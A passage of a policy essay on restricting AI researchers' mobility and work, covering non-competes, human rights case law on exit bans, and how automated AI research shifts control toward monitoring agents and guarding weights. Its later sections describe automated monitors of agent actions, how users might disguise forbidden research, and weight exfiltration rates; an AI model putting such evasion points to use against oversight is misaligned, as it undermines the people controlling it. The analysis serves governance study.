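A South Korean law on strategic industries, in force since August 2022, lets companies that hold a designated technology, in semiconductors for example, have the government recognise named employees as specialists. A company can then sign contracts with these employees that limit moves to foreign competitors and require them to report new jobs after they leave. If it fears a leak, it can apply for their entry and exit records. South Korea's patent office also began hiring veteran chip engineers as examiners in 2023, starting with 30, partly to keep them from taking jobs in China.

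Korean courts enforce restrictions on changing jobs, but slowly. A memory-chip researcher left SK Hynix in July 2022 with a two-year ban on joining competitors and later joined its American rival Micron. SK Hynix asked for an injunction in August 2023. The court granted it at the end of February 2024, when less than five months of the ban remained, and set a penalty of 10 million won (about $7,500) for each day of violation.

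Taiwan requires people who work on "national core key technologies" with a set level of government funding to get official approval before travelling to China, and the requirement continues for three years after they leave the job. Violators can be fined NT$2 million to NT$10 million (roughly $60,000 to $300,000). The first list of these technologies, published in December 2023, had 22 entries, including chip manufacturing at 14 nanometres and below. The funding condition excludes many engineers at private companies. In 2021, the labour ministry also told recruitment firms to take down advertisements for jobs in China.

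These rules came too late for Taiwan's best-known case. Liang Mong-song, a senior research manager, left the chip-maker TSMC in 2009 and formally joined Samsung in 2011, after his non-compete period had ended. TSMC sued, and in 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of that year. In 2017 he became co-chief executive of SMIC in China, which began producing 14-nanometre chips two years later. SMIC had thousands of other engineers, so he does not deserve all the credit. But the TSMC secrets he knew were eight years old when he joined, so they can't have been his main contribution, whereas his skill at running a development programme was still useful.

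### Non-compete terms and paid leave

Employers can use non-compete clauses in contracts to bar former employees from joining a rival for a fixed period. California doesn't enforce these clauses, which is one reason researchers move so easily between companies around San Francisco. The US Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most non-competes nationwide in 2024, but a court in Texas blocked the rule, and the agency dropped its appeal the following year. Chinese law allows non-competes for up to two years if the employer pays compensation.

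Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was keeping some departing researchers in Britain on full pay for six months or a year while forbidding them to work for competitors. This leave is longer than most estimates of how far followers trail the leading companies, so much of what a researcher knew about unpublished methods would be out of date by the end of it. Paid leave is gentler than holding Zippe in Kiev was, and people agree to it in advance. A year of leave for 150 key people at $2 million each would cost $300 million.

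The best evidence on how non-competes affect inventors comes from Michigan, where a 1985 antitrust law also repealed the state's ban on enforcing them, apparently unintentionally. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, used patent records to track inventors' moves between employers and compared the change in Michigan with the change in states that still refused to enforce non-competes. Job moves in Michigan fell by about 8% relative to those states, and by more among inventors with skills specific to one firm or a narrow technical field.

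The comparison is fairly convincing because nobody had planned the change, but it covers only inventors with several patents, and a car-making state in the 1980s is very different from an AI company. The effect is also small. If 10% of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at top AI companies changed employers each year, an 8% reduction would mean 460 moves instead of 500. A government could enforce a ban more strictly than a company enforces a contract. But a later study by Marx and Fleming with Jasjit Singh found that Michigan's change also encouraged inventors to leave for states without such clauses, and that the most productive were the most likely to go. A country that restricts its AI researchers might similarly lose them to countries that do not.

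### Foreign-born researchers and the China Initiative

Restrictions by nationality would affect a large part of the American AI workforce. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad as of July 2023. According to the 2022 edition of MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker*, 38% of the top researchers at American institutions took their first degree in China, slightly more than the share who took it in the United States. Just Security gives 38% as the share among authors at leading AI conferences, so the figure should be treated with some care. The companies do not publish their own numbers.

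The China Initiative offers some evidence of how researchers react to suspicion. The US Justice Department ran the programme from November 2018 to February 2022 to prosecute economic espionage, but many of its cases against academics concerned undisclosed ties to China, and several collapsed. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, PNAS, 2023) reports a survey of 1,304 university scientists of Chinese descent in the winter of 2021–22, in which 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. The survey was distributed through an Asian American scholars' organisation, and worried people may have been more likely to answer.

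The team also used publication records to count scientists of Chinese descent who began their careers in the United States and later switched to an institution abroad. The number rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and the share who went to China grew from about half to two-thirds. According to a summary from Stanford's Center on China's Economy and Institutions, the number rose 75% after the initiative began.

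Departures were growing long before the initiative began, so that last figure is weaker evidence against it than it sounds. A steady rise from 900 to 2,621 over eleven years works out to about 10% a year. At that rate, the average for 2019–2021 would be about 74% above the 2010–2018 average even without the initiative. China was offering better salaries and laboratories throughout, and the pandemic disrupted careers in the last two years. The survey suggests that fear made some people want to leave, but the departure counts alone can't show how many left because of it.

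In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace traced 100 prominent Chinese AI researchers who had been at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at one. They had stayed through the China Initiative, when the companies competing for them were free to hire them and let them use every model.

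## Human rights limits on controlling researchers

Those 87 researchers stayed without being forced to. If a government tried to keep researchers in the country or stop some of their work, it would be restricting rights that most states have accepted by treaty. National security can justify restrictions on most of these rights, but the government has to show that each restriction would work and that no milder one would.

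### The rights and who has accepted them

The United Nations adopted the two main treaties in 1966: the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (ICESCR).

| Right | What the treaty protects | When a state may limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving a country | ICCPR Article 12: everyone is free to leave any country, including their own | By law, where necessary for national security, public order, public health or morals, or other people's rights |
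| Expression | ICCPR Article 19: freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds | By law, where necessary, on similar grounds |
| Privacy | ICCPR Article 17: no arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy, family, home or correspondence | The article lists no grounds, but any interference must be lawful and not arbitrary |
| Work | ICESCR Article 6: the chance to earn a living by work one freely chooses or accepts | By law, only to promote the general welfare in a democratic society, and compatibly with the nature of the right |
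| Research | ICESCR Article 15: states must respect the freedom indispensable for scientific research | Same as for work |

A committee of independent experts monitors each treaty and publishes general comments on how to interpret it. These comments don't bind governments, but courts use them. *Innovating in uncharted terrain*, by Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann, notes that the general comment on science isn't binding.

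Under the Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 27* (1999), a restriction on leaving a country must be able to achieve its purpose, be the least intrusive way to do so, and be proportionate to the interest it protects. A state fails this test if it stops people from leaving merely because they hold state secrets. The committee had already objected to exit-visa rules for such people in its 1992 concluding observations on Belarus. The committee also criticises restrictions on family members travelling together, which resemble the family approvals that China reportedly requires.

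The United Nations Human Rights Committee says in General Comment No. 34, on freedom of expression, that official-secrets laws should not generally cover scientific progress. A government that restricts a publication must show a "direct and immediate connection" between the publication and a specific threat. This connection would be hard to show for most papers on training methods, because any harm would come years later and through many other people's work.

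In *General comment No. 25 on science and economic, social and cultural rights* (2020), the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights says that researchers should be free to choose their aims and methods, work with colleagues abroad and leave a project that their conscience rejects. They also have a right in principle to publish their results. The committee accepts some limits, but it places a strict burden on states to justify any restriction on the content of research.

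These rights don't bind the main AI states equally:

| State | ICCPR | ICESCR |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Ratified 1992 | Signed, not ratified |
| China | Signed, not ratified | Ratified 2001 |
| Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Israel, Japan, Netherlands, South Korea | Ratified | Ratified |
| United Arab Emirates | Not a party | Not a party |

The United States and China would have to lead any worldwide regime, but they are bound by different treaties. China has ratified the ICESCR, which requires it to respect freedom of research, but not the ICCPR, which protects the right to leave a country. The United States has ratified only the ICCPR, and American courts don't apply it directly because the Senate attached a declaration to that effect when it consented to ratification. Neither country lets individuals complain to the committees that monitor the treaties, so a researcher in either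 one would have to rely mostly on national law.

### Three travel bans in Russia

European researchers can turn to a stronger court, the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which enforces the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention's Protocol No. 4 guarantees the right to leave a country in nearly the same words as the ICCPR. France and Germany have ratified the protocol, but Britain has not. The court has ruled in three cases where Russia barred people from travelling abroad because they had once known state secrets.

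In *Bartik v. Russia* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights ruled on the case of Arkadiy Bartik, who joined a state bureau that designed rockets and space equipment in 1977 and resigned in August 1996. A few months later, his father fell ill in Germany. Bartik applied for the passport that Russians need for foreign travel, but officials refused to issue one until 2001. The Russian courts considered only whether the information he had seen was still secret.

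The Strasbourg judges accepted that the travel ban had a basis in law and that national security was a legitimate aim. But they found the ban unnecessary, because the government could not explain how keeping Bartik in Russia protected national security. Such a ban had helped to keep secrets in when the Soviet state also censored letters and banned unsupervised contact with foreigners, but by the 1990s Bartik could write to foreigners or meet them in Russia. The court awarded him €3,000 for distress. He had been unable to go abroad for 24 years, and once the ban expired he moved to the United States.

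Sergey Soltysyak's case was harder because he was an officer at the Baikonur launch site and knew the results of secret rocket tests. He had also signed a contract accepting a five-year restriction and received a 20% pay rise. The government argued that foreign intelligence services or terrorists might abduct him. In *Soltysyak v. Russia* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights called this "mere conjecture" because nobody had assessed his individual risk. It added that Russia was by then the only member of the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the Convention, with such a ban, and so needed a particularly compelling reason for it.

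Ten more people won their case at the European Court of Human Rights in *Berkovich and Others v. Russia* (2018). Gennadiy Berkovich had worked on air defence weapons, and his employer had sent him to France, China and Greece while his knowledge of secrets was still recent. He lost the right to travel abroad only after he resigned. Igor Boldyrev had visited his parents in Estonia more than ten times while serving in the army. After he left, officials refused him a passport. A Moscow court ruled that his parents' poor health was "of no legal significance", and in 2009 he missed his mother's funeral.

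Russia argued again that the applicants had agreed to the restriction. The judges replied that the applicants could not influence the terms of these standard contracts, and that the extra pay was for handling secrets, not for the years of restriction afterwards. An AI company's employees might have more bargaining power. But if a single sanctioned project offered the only lawful jobs in the field, its employees would have about as little choice as Boldyrev had.

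The court's main argument, that people can send information without travelling, is convincing for files and facts. It is weaker for skill, which often passes only in person, as it did with the TEA laser. An AI researcher who spends a year at a rival company can teach far more than they could by email. That supports restricting work for certain foreign employers, but not stopping someone from visiting a sick parent. A researcher could also advise a foreign team by video or run its experiments remotely, so even with an exit ban, much skill could still be passed on unless the state also controlled communications.

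Russia also shows that a judgment may change little. It promised to end these bans when it joined the Council of Europe in 1996 but still had them 22 years later, after losing twice at the European Court of Human Rights. It ceased to be a party to the Convention in 2022, following its invasion of Ukraine.

### American cases on passports, jobs and publication

In the United States, the most relevant precedents on travel concern Communists. In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the State Department could not deny the artist Rockwell Kent a passport over his alleged Communist ties. The majority considered travel part of the liberty that the Fifth Amendment protects. But it decided the case on the narrower ground that Congress had not given the department this power, and did not decide what Congress could authorise.

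In *Aptheker v. Secretary of State* (1964), the US Supreme Court struck down a 1950 law that made it a crime for members of registered Communist organisations to apply for or use a passport. The Court objected that the law applied regardless of what a member knew or believed, where the person was going and why. Even a trip to see a relative in Ireland would have been illegal. A law that kept every former frontier AI researcher in the country would have much the same fault, although a researcher's know-how is better evidence of possible harm than party membership was.

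The government has more power over an individual who is actually causing damage. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the Court let it revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing the agency's staff and sources abroad.

In *United States v. Robel* (1967), the US Supreme Court held that a law barring Communist Party members from working at defence facilities violated their freedom of association. Eugene Robel, a party member, was a machinist at a Seattle shipyard, and his job became illegal when the government designated the shipyard a defence facility. The Court found the law too broad because it covered all members and all jobs, sensitive or not. The government had relied on its power to wage war, but the Court said that power was still subject to constitutional limits. The Court expected that Congress could still keep risky people out of sensitive posts with a narrower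 law.

People who join a secret project can lose much of their right to publish. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had agreed to submit any writing about the agency for review before publication, but in 1977 he published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. The government did not claim that the book contained classified information, but in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the US Supreme Court made him hand over his profits. A national AI project could probably demand similar agreements from its staff. It would be much harder to impose them on people who had learned to train models at a private company and had never promised the government anything.

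Daniel Bernstein, who had made no such promise, was a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley when the State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence to publish an encryption program. He sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled that source code was speech, and in 1999 an appeals panel agreed, two to one, that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint (a ban imposed before publication). The full appeals court withdrew the panel's decision in order to rehear the case, so the decision is not binding precedent. The government relaxed its rules before the court could rehear it. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but did not decide whether the export rules were valid.

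As in the *Progressive* case on the hydrogen bomb article, the government gave up before a higher court could settle how far it may restrict an outsider's own work. AI training code would probably count as speech too, but it also does things when someone runs it, so judges might protect it less than a paper.

### Four controls put to the test

The treaties and the Strasbourg judgments suggest five questions about any control on researchers. Does a clear and public law allow it? Does it have a legitimate aim? Would it work, and would a milder one work as well? Is the burden reasonable given what the control achieves? Can the researcher challenge it before an independent body? A regime meant to prevent a catastrophe would have a legitimate aim, so most cases depend on the other four questions.

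A confidential register of people with frontier know-how mainly affects privacy. Even if the list itself is secret, a public law would have to say who belongs on it, what it records, who may read it and when officials must delete an entry. A register would help officials identify the people they need to interview or pay. A milder version might record only names, employers and fields of work, leaving out travel and family. The people listed should be able to see and correct their own entries, even though outsiders could not see them.

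Courts have accepted registers of this kind. In 1977 the US Supreme Court unanimously upheld a New York database of patients who took certain prescription drugs, partly because of its safeguards. In 2006 the European Court of Human Rights let Sweden refuse people full access to their security files, but found the government had no good reason to keep decades-old entries on four of the five applicants. A narrow register of AI researchers would probably survive a legal challenge. Its worst flaw is that a foreign intelligence service that stole it would have a list of people to recruit.

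A duty to report job changes is easier still to defend. A law could require former project staff to name any new employer within 30 days, for perhaps three years after leaving. This would show officials where skills are going without stopping anyone from taking a job. Someone planning to help a secret project would not report it, but a failure to report is much easier to prove than banned research. A fine would be a proportionate penalty for a late report, but prison would not. The person could appeal to an ordinary court. If officials used the reports to veto jobs, the duty would become much harsher, and the veto would need its own justification.

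A ban on a type of research must first be precise enough for people to tell from the law whether their work is legal. The test in MIRI's draft is whether a method "significantly" raises capability, which a researcher often couldn't know until the experiment was over. The draft also provides for rulings on doubtful cases, which would help, especially if researchers could appeal them to experts outside the agency that made them.

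The ban also has to be necessary. A government would need to explain why it couldn't just control chips, and the best answer is that better algorithms steadily weaken any cap on computation. That answer supports a ban on large experiments more strongly than a ban on theory or teaching. Bans on research with substances controlled under drug treaties are a useful comparison. The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights treats these bans as limits that need justification and wants states to revise them regularly, because officials classified some drugs as medically useless on poor evidence. An AI ban could plausibly pass if officials reviewed it every two years and compensated people who lost their work. An open-ended ban on anything that might improve general-purpose models probably would not.

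An exit ban on everyone with frontier know-how would most likely breach human rights law. A clear statute could supply the legal basis, as Russia's did. But the ban wouldn't stop people from sending information abroad, and milder measures are available, such as requiring researchers to report their jobs or prohibiting them from working for particular foreign projects. The burden on people with family abroad would be severe, and a right of appeal would be of little use if judges could check only whether the ban covered the person, as in Russia. A court order against one person, based on evidence that they planned to take secrets to a rival, would be much easier to justify, particularly if it expired after a few months unless a judge renewed it.

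### Catastrophic risk and declared emergencies

Supporters of stricter controls can argue that these cases concerned ordinary secrets, and that no leak about a rocket test could have killed everyone. Suppose that barring 5,000 researchers from travelling lowered by one in a million the chance of an AI catastrophe that would kill eight billion people. The expected saving would be 8,000 lives, and most people would think that worth the travel ban. The precautionary principle, which the UN committee endorses in its comment on science, also allows governments to act against serious and irreversible harm before the evidence is certain. Judge Warren's point in the *Progressive* case, that some judicial mistakes can't be undone, would apply here.

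I think the argument makes a strong case that the ban is proportionate, but it doesn't show that the ban would work. Nobody can estimate a one-in-a-million change in such a risk, and the ban could increase the risk instead, because researchers might emigrate before it took effect and whistleblowers could be trapped in the country they wanted to report. The same arithmetic would justify imprisoning all 5,000 for life, which suggests that it should not be used alone. The committee also applies the precautionary principle more broadly to the use of scientific results than to research. It wants the public to debate the risks openly, which would be impossible if the government relied on secret evidence.

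A government could instead declare an emergency. Article 4 of the ICCPR lets a state suspend (or "derogate from") some rights if an officially proclaimed emergency threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. Media Defence points out that the list of rights a state may never suspend does not include freedom of expression. It also omits the rights to leave and to privacy. It does include freedom of thought, so even in an emergency a state could not forbid someone to think about algorithms. The ICESCR has no derogation clause, and limits on research would still have to meet its ordinary test.

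After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain derogated from the European Convention on Human Rights so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. In *A and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a state need not wait for a disaster before derogating. But it found the detentions unlawful because Britain did not detain its own citizens who posed a similar threat. An AI emergency measure that applied only to foreign researchers, as the US Commerce Department's June 2026 letter did, could fail for the same reason.

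Duration is a bigger obstacle for a halt. The Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29* (2001) treats derogation as temporary and makes a return to normal the state's main objective. A regime meant to last for decades has no obvious date for that return. Derogations can last for years. Britain kept one over Northern Ireland from 1988 to 2001, and the European Court of Human Rights upheld it in 1993. But it let police hold terrorism suspects for up to seven days, under safeguards that the judges examined closely. An exit ban could stop thousands of people who are not suspected of anything from leaving the country for much of their working lives.

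## Whether automated AI research makes controls on people obsolete

A government would find it even harder to justify keeping researchers in the country if AI systems could do their work. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any international agreement takes effect.

### Know-how on a hard drive

At present, a secret project needs both human experts and chips. Once models are good enough at research, Scher writes, "only compute is needed". Anyone with the weights and enough chips could have the model look for better training methods, even if nobody on the project had ever trained a frontier model. A register of experts or a cooling-off period would then do little to contain the know-how. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* discusses systems that could fully build their own successors, but says AI cannot yet do this.

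AI systems already supply some practical knowledge that researchers used to get from colleagues. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that several teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues fix their experiments, but attendance has fallen and one team has stopped holding them. Researchers seem to be getting that help from coding agents, AI systems that write and run code with little supervision. In the 1970s, laser builders had to telephone one another for similar advice.

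OpenAI's agents work inside the company's private code. Someone who stole only the weights would have a capable research model but not that code. The model might work out what the code contained, though that would take time and chips.

Weights are also easier to guard than people in one respect. Zippe left the Soviet Union with a centrifuge design in his head, but nobody can memorise a terabyte of numbers. A company can keep the weights on a few servers and limit how fast data leaves them. At 100 megabits a second, copying a terabyte takes about 22 hours, which gives a security team some chance to notice. But a thief who does get a copy has an exact one and can run as many instances as the available chips allow.

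### How much of the work AI does

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company used an AI classifier to judge how often agents succeeded at tasks its researchers had given them. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention.

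The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents succeed on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35% of those that involved launching them. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, they still struggle with research judgement and experiment planning, and work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes.

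Anthropic measures the share of research tasks that its Claude models lead, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, the AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and had not reached AL5 in any area measured.

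Claude agents also produced these ratings. *Inteligența artificială își face urmași* (Vlădescu, 2026) describes how one agent searched internal messages and documents and found about 15,000 tasks, a second investigated how staff and AI had done the work, and a third rated the AI's contribution. Written records may omit conversations in which people decided what to try, so the index could overstate Claude's role. The 74% of work that Claude does not lead may also include the most important decisions.

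An outside test was less favorable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents work on research questions in two case studies. The agents did the engineering, but the original authors rejected the results. Two cases is a very small sample, and researchers may judge work on their own questions harshly, but they also know better than most people what a good answer would look like.

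Anthropic's tests, by contrast, suggest that its models can outperform human researchers on some research tasks. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, cites a test on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers, given similar time, improved it by 23%. In another test, the models proposed a better next step than the human researcher 64% of the time. However, Anthropic chose the 129 moments in this test because the human's decision had left room for improvement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self-improvement could end in lost human control*.

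Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that benchmarks may not reflect how far companies have automated their research. One measure they propose instead is the share of research spending that goes to capital. If a company's spending shifted from salaries to chips, inspectors might see in its accounts that AI was replacing researchers, even without access to its models.

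### Whether research has become faster

In August 2026 Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff. It concluded in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

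METR's conclusion is compatible with Anthropic's. If the pace doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one. AI therefore made the work about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2), which is less than double. The true figure may be a little higher, because researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period.

Estimates of the acceleration depend a lot on the method. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's own capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. IFP reports that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration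 as of August. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator thezvi, argues that the change is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Employees claimed in informal polls that the newest of these models made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence.

Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that publishing it risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Anthropic evidently thinks its methods for speeding up research with AI are valuable. The employees who developed those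 methods presumably remember them, so controls on people still had something to protect in late 2026.

### Fewer people, but a longer list

People still choose what AI companies work on. In September OpenAI said its staff set research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up a system. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what its agents wrote. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helps them and seldom contributes entirely on its own.

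As AI takes over more tasks, the remaining ones limit the pace. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at the company, an example of Amdahl's law. If AI does a share $p$ of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole project becomes at most

$$S = \frac{1}{1-p}$$

times as fast. With 90% of the work automated, the limit is 10 times. The people who do the last tenth are then more valuable to a rival than they were before.

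A regime could find it easier to guard a smaller group. If AI reduced the 150 key people to 15, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking in any year, the chance of ten years without a leak would rise from 86% to over 98%. But a smaller secret project would have fewer potential whistleblowers.

Automation may reduce the number of experts a project needs, but it also makes more people capable of doing the work. An engineer who couldn't have managed a large training run in 2024 might do so with an agent that watches the run and diagnoses failures. MIRI's estimate of about 5,000 technical staff at the top companies would then leave out many people who could help a rival.

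A register could then list people based on what they can access instead of what they know, as Just Security's vetting proposal does. Someone who can copy the weights, approve a large allocation of chips or switch off monitoring is dangerous even without research talent. The company already records who has these permissions, and can withdraw them when someone leaves.

### How many chips a hidden project would need

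Even a perfect AI researcher needs chips to test ideas. If a shortage of experiments limits progress, adding thousands of AI researchers helps little, and a serious secret project must have a large cluster that inspectors might find. If good thinking can replace most experiments, a small cluster may be enough. Scher notes that nobody has publicly established the extent to which computing power limits frontier research, and that previous studies disagree.

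Economists often describe such a question with this formula:

$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here $R$ is the pace of research, $K$ is the computing power available for experiments and $L$ is research labour, human or AI. All three equal 1 for a leading company today. The equal weights are only for illustration. The number $\rho$ describes how easily labour can replace computing power. If $\rho$ is negative, even unlimited labour cannot raise the pace above $2^{-1/\rho}K$.

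| Value of $\rho$ | Fastest pace with today's chips | Chips a hidden project needs to match today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times today's | 50% of the company's |
| −0.4 | 5.7 times | 18% |
| −0.2 | 32 times | 3% |
| 0 or above | No limit | No minimum |

If the company used 100,000 H100-equivalents for experiments, a hidden project with unlimited AI labour would need 50,000 in the first case and about 3,000 in the third. The electricity use of 50,000 chips would be hard to hide, but a cluster of 3,000 might escape notice, especially inside a larger industrial site. In the last case, controlling chips would hardly limit research.

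Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how fast AI might improve, suggested in a 2023 talk that software progress could become about ten times as fast once AI could fully automate the research. The summary in *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* adds that bottlenecks such as diminishing returns might prevent this. In 2025 he argued that limited computing power was unlikely to stop such an acceleration early on. Better algorithms let experiments use less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them, and capable AI researchers could also design each experiment more carefully.

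The main reply is that important experiments have to be large. For example, a small test would have understated the transformer's advantage, which grew with scale.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to settle the matter with data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labour could easily replace computing power. But when they accounted for the growth of frontier models, which makes realistic experiments need more computing power every year, more of either was of little use without more of the other. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether researchers can learn what they need from experiments far smaller than a frontier model.

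Evidence from inside the companies is only suggestive. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months from computing power, data or algorithms, but it was not confident. Anthropic also has enormous clusters, so its experience is weak evidence about a team with 16 chips. OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Taken literally, these answers mean that losing 30% of the computing power would hurt as much as losing 40% of the staff.

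A hidden project also needs chips to run its AI researchers. Generating one token takes about two operations per active parameter, or 10¹¹ FLOP for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. An H100 can theoretically do about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, but might achieve a tenth of that in practice. Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, could then produce about 16,000 tokens a second, enough for some 300 agents writing 50 tokens a second each. Memory limits might reduce that number considerably, and no capacity would be left for experiments. By comparison, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its main internal platform in August. Still, MIRI justified the limit partly by how long 16 chips would take to train a model. That limit looks too generous if the same chips could run as many AI researchers as a small research institute employs.

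### Watching AI systems instead of people

Scher thinks automation makes enforcement harder in some ways and easier in others. AI systems, particularly small models that run on consumer hardware, are trivial to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers. But intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections. An inspector can read everything an agent writes without violating its rights under the human rights treaties, which give AI agents no right to privacy.

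Mint reports that Anthropic already uses an automated monitor to check every action its AI agents propose before they carry it out. In August the monitor examined more than a billion decisions and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. A government that tried to monitor human researchers this thoroughly would probably lose in court.

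Inspectors could adapt such systems to look for restricted research in users' requests, the tools agents use and the answers they give. Scher expects this to be fairly easy to add to existing monitoring, but expects it to be very difficult to prove to a foreign inspector that the monitoring is complete. Users might also disguise forbidden research as permitted work. The people giving the instructions do have a right to privacy, and monitoring every request to every capable model would expose the questions of millions of people who have nothing to do with AI research. The legal advantage is therefore greatest inside AI companies and much smaller among the public.

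Monitoring also works only on chips that inspectors know about. A regime could allow only approved models to run on these chips. Scher compares this to digital rights management, which is meant to stop people from copying films and music, and admits that such technology has a poor record. Restricting only the most capable models may also shift research to other models. In August, OpenAI limited research with its Astra model. In the research it analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but increased use of other models offset about 85% of the decline.

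If a model could do the research by itself, guarding its weights would matter more than controls on people. Scher doubts that corporate security would withstand a well-resourced state. IFP wants US agencies to agree on guidelines for securing weights and to test them in a government facility. Protecting the weights would not help, though, if another developer released a similar model. If downloadable models kept following closed ones as quickly as they have recently, anyone might be able to download a model capable of doing the research less than a year after the first one appeared.

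The surest way to avoid that is not to train research-capable models. Scher, for example, suggests limiting computer code to 5% of a model's training data and requiring the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. The first rule would make models worse at ordinary programming, one of their most profitable uses. The second is unreliable because nobody can yet establish the upper limit of what a model can do.

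### Partial and full automation

Controls on people lose their value gradually, and some lose it much sooner than others.

| Control | While research still needs people | If AI can do all the research |
|---|---|---|
| Job reporting and travel rules for experts | Slow down rivals that lack experienced staff | Hardly affect anyone who has the weights and chips |
| Vetting people with access to weights | Protects a valuable research tool | Protects most of the know-how |
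| Whistleblower rewards | Work best against large research teams | Depend on officials, builders and suppliers |
| Monitoring requests to AI systems | Reveals part of the research | Could reveal nearly all of it, on known chips |
| Finding and counting chips | Limits experiments and training | Also limits the number of AI researchers |

By the end of 2026, the companies' own figures still put them in the middle column, but that does not mean they have plenty of time. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking that research could accelerate substantially before full automation. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A simple METR forecast cited by IFP projects that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. If a government took several years to pass laws, list researchers and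 negotiate inspections, much of the system could be out of date soon after it began.

Even if AI research were fully automated, someone would still have to obtain the chips, start the model and tell it what to do, unless the AI system was acting without permission. A government could punish those people for what they did, whether or not they understood the research. It would have much less reason to restrict a retired engineer who knew how to train a model but had neither the weights nor the chips.
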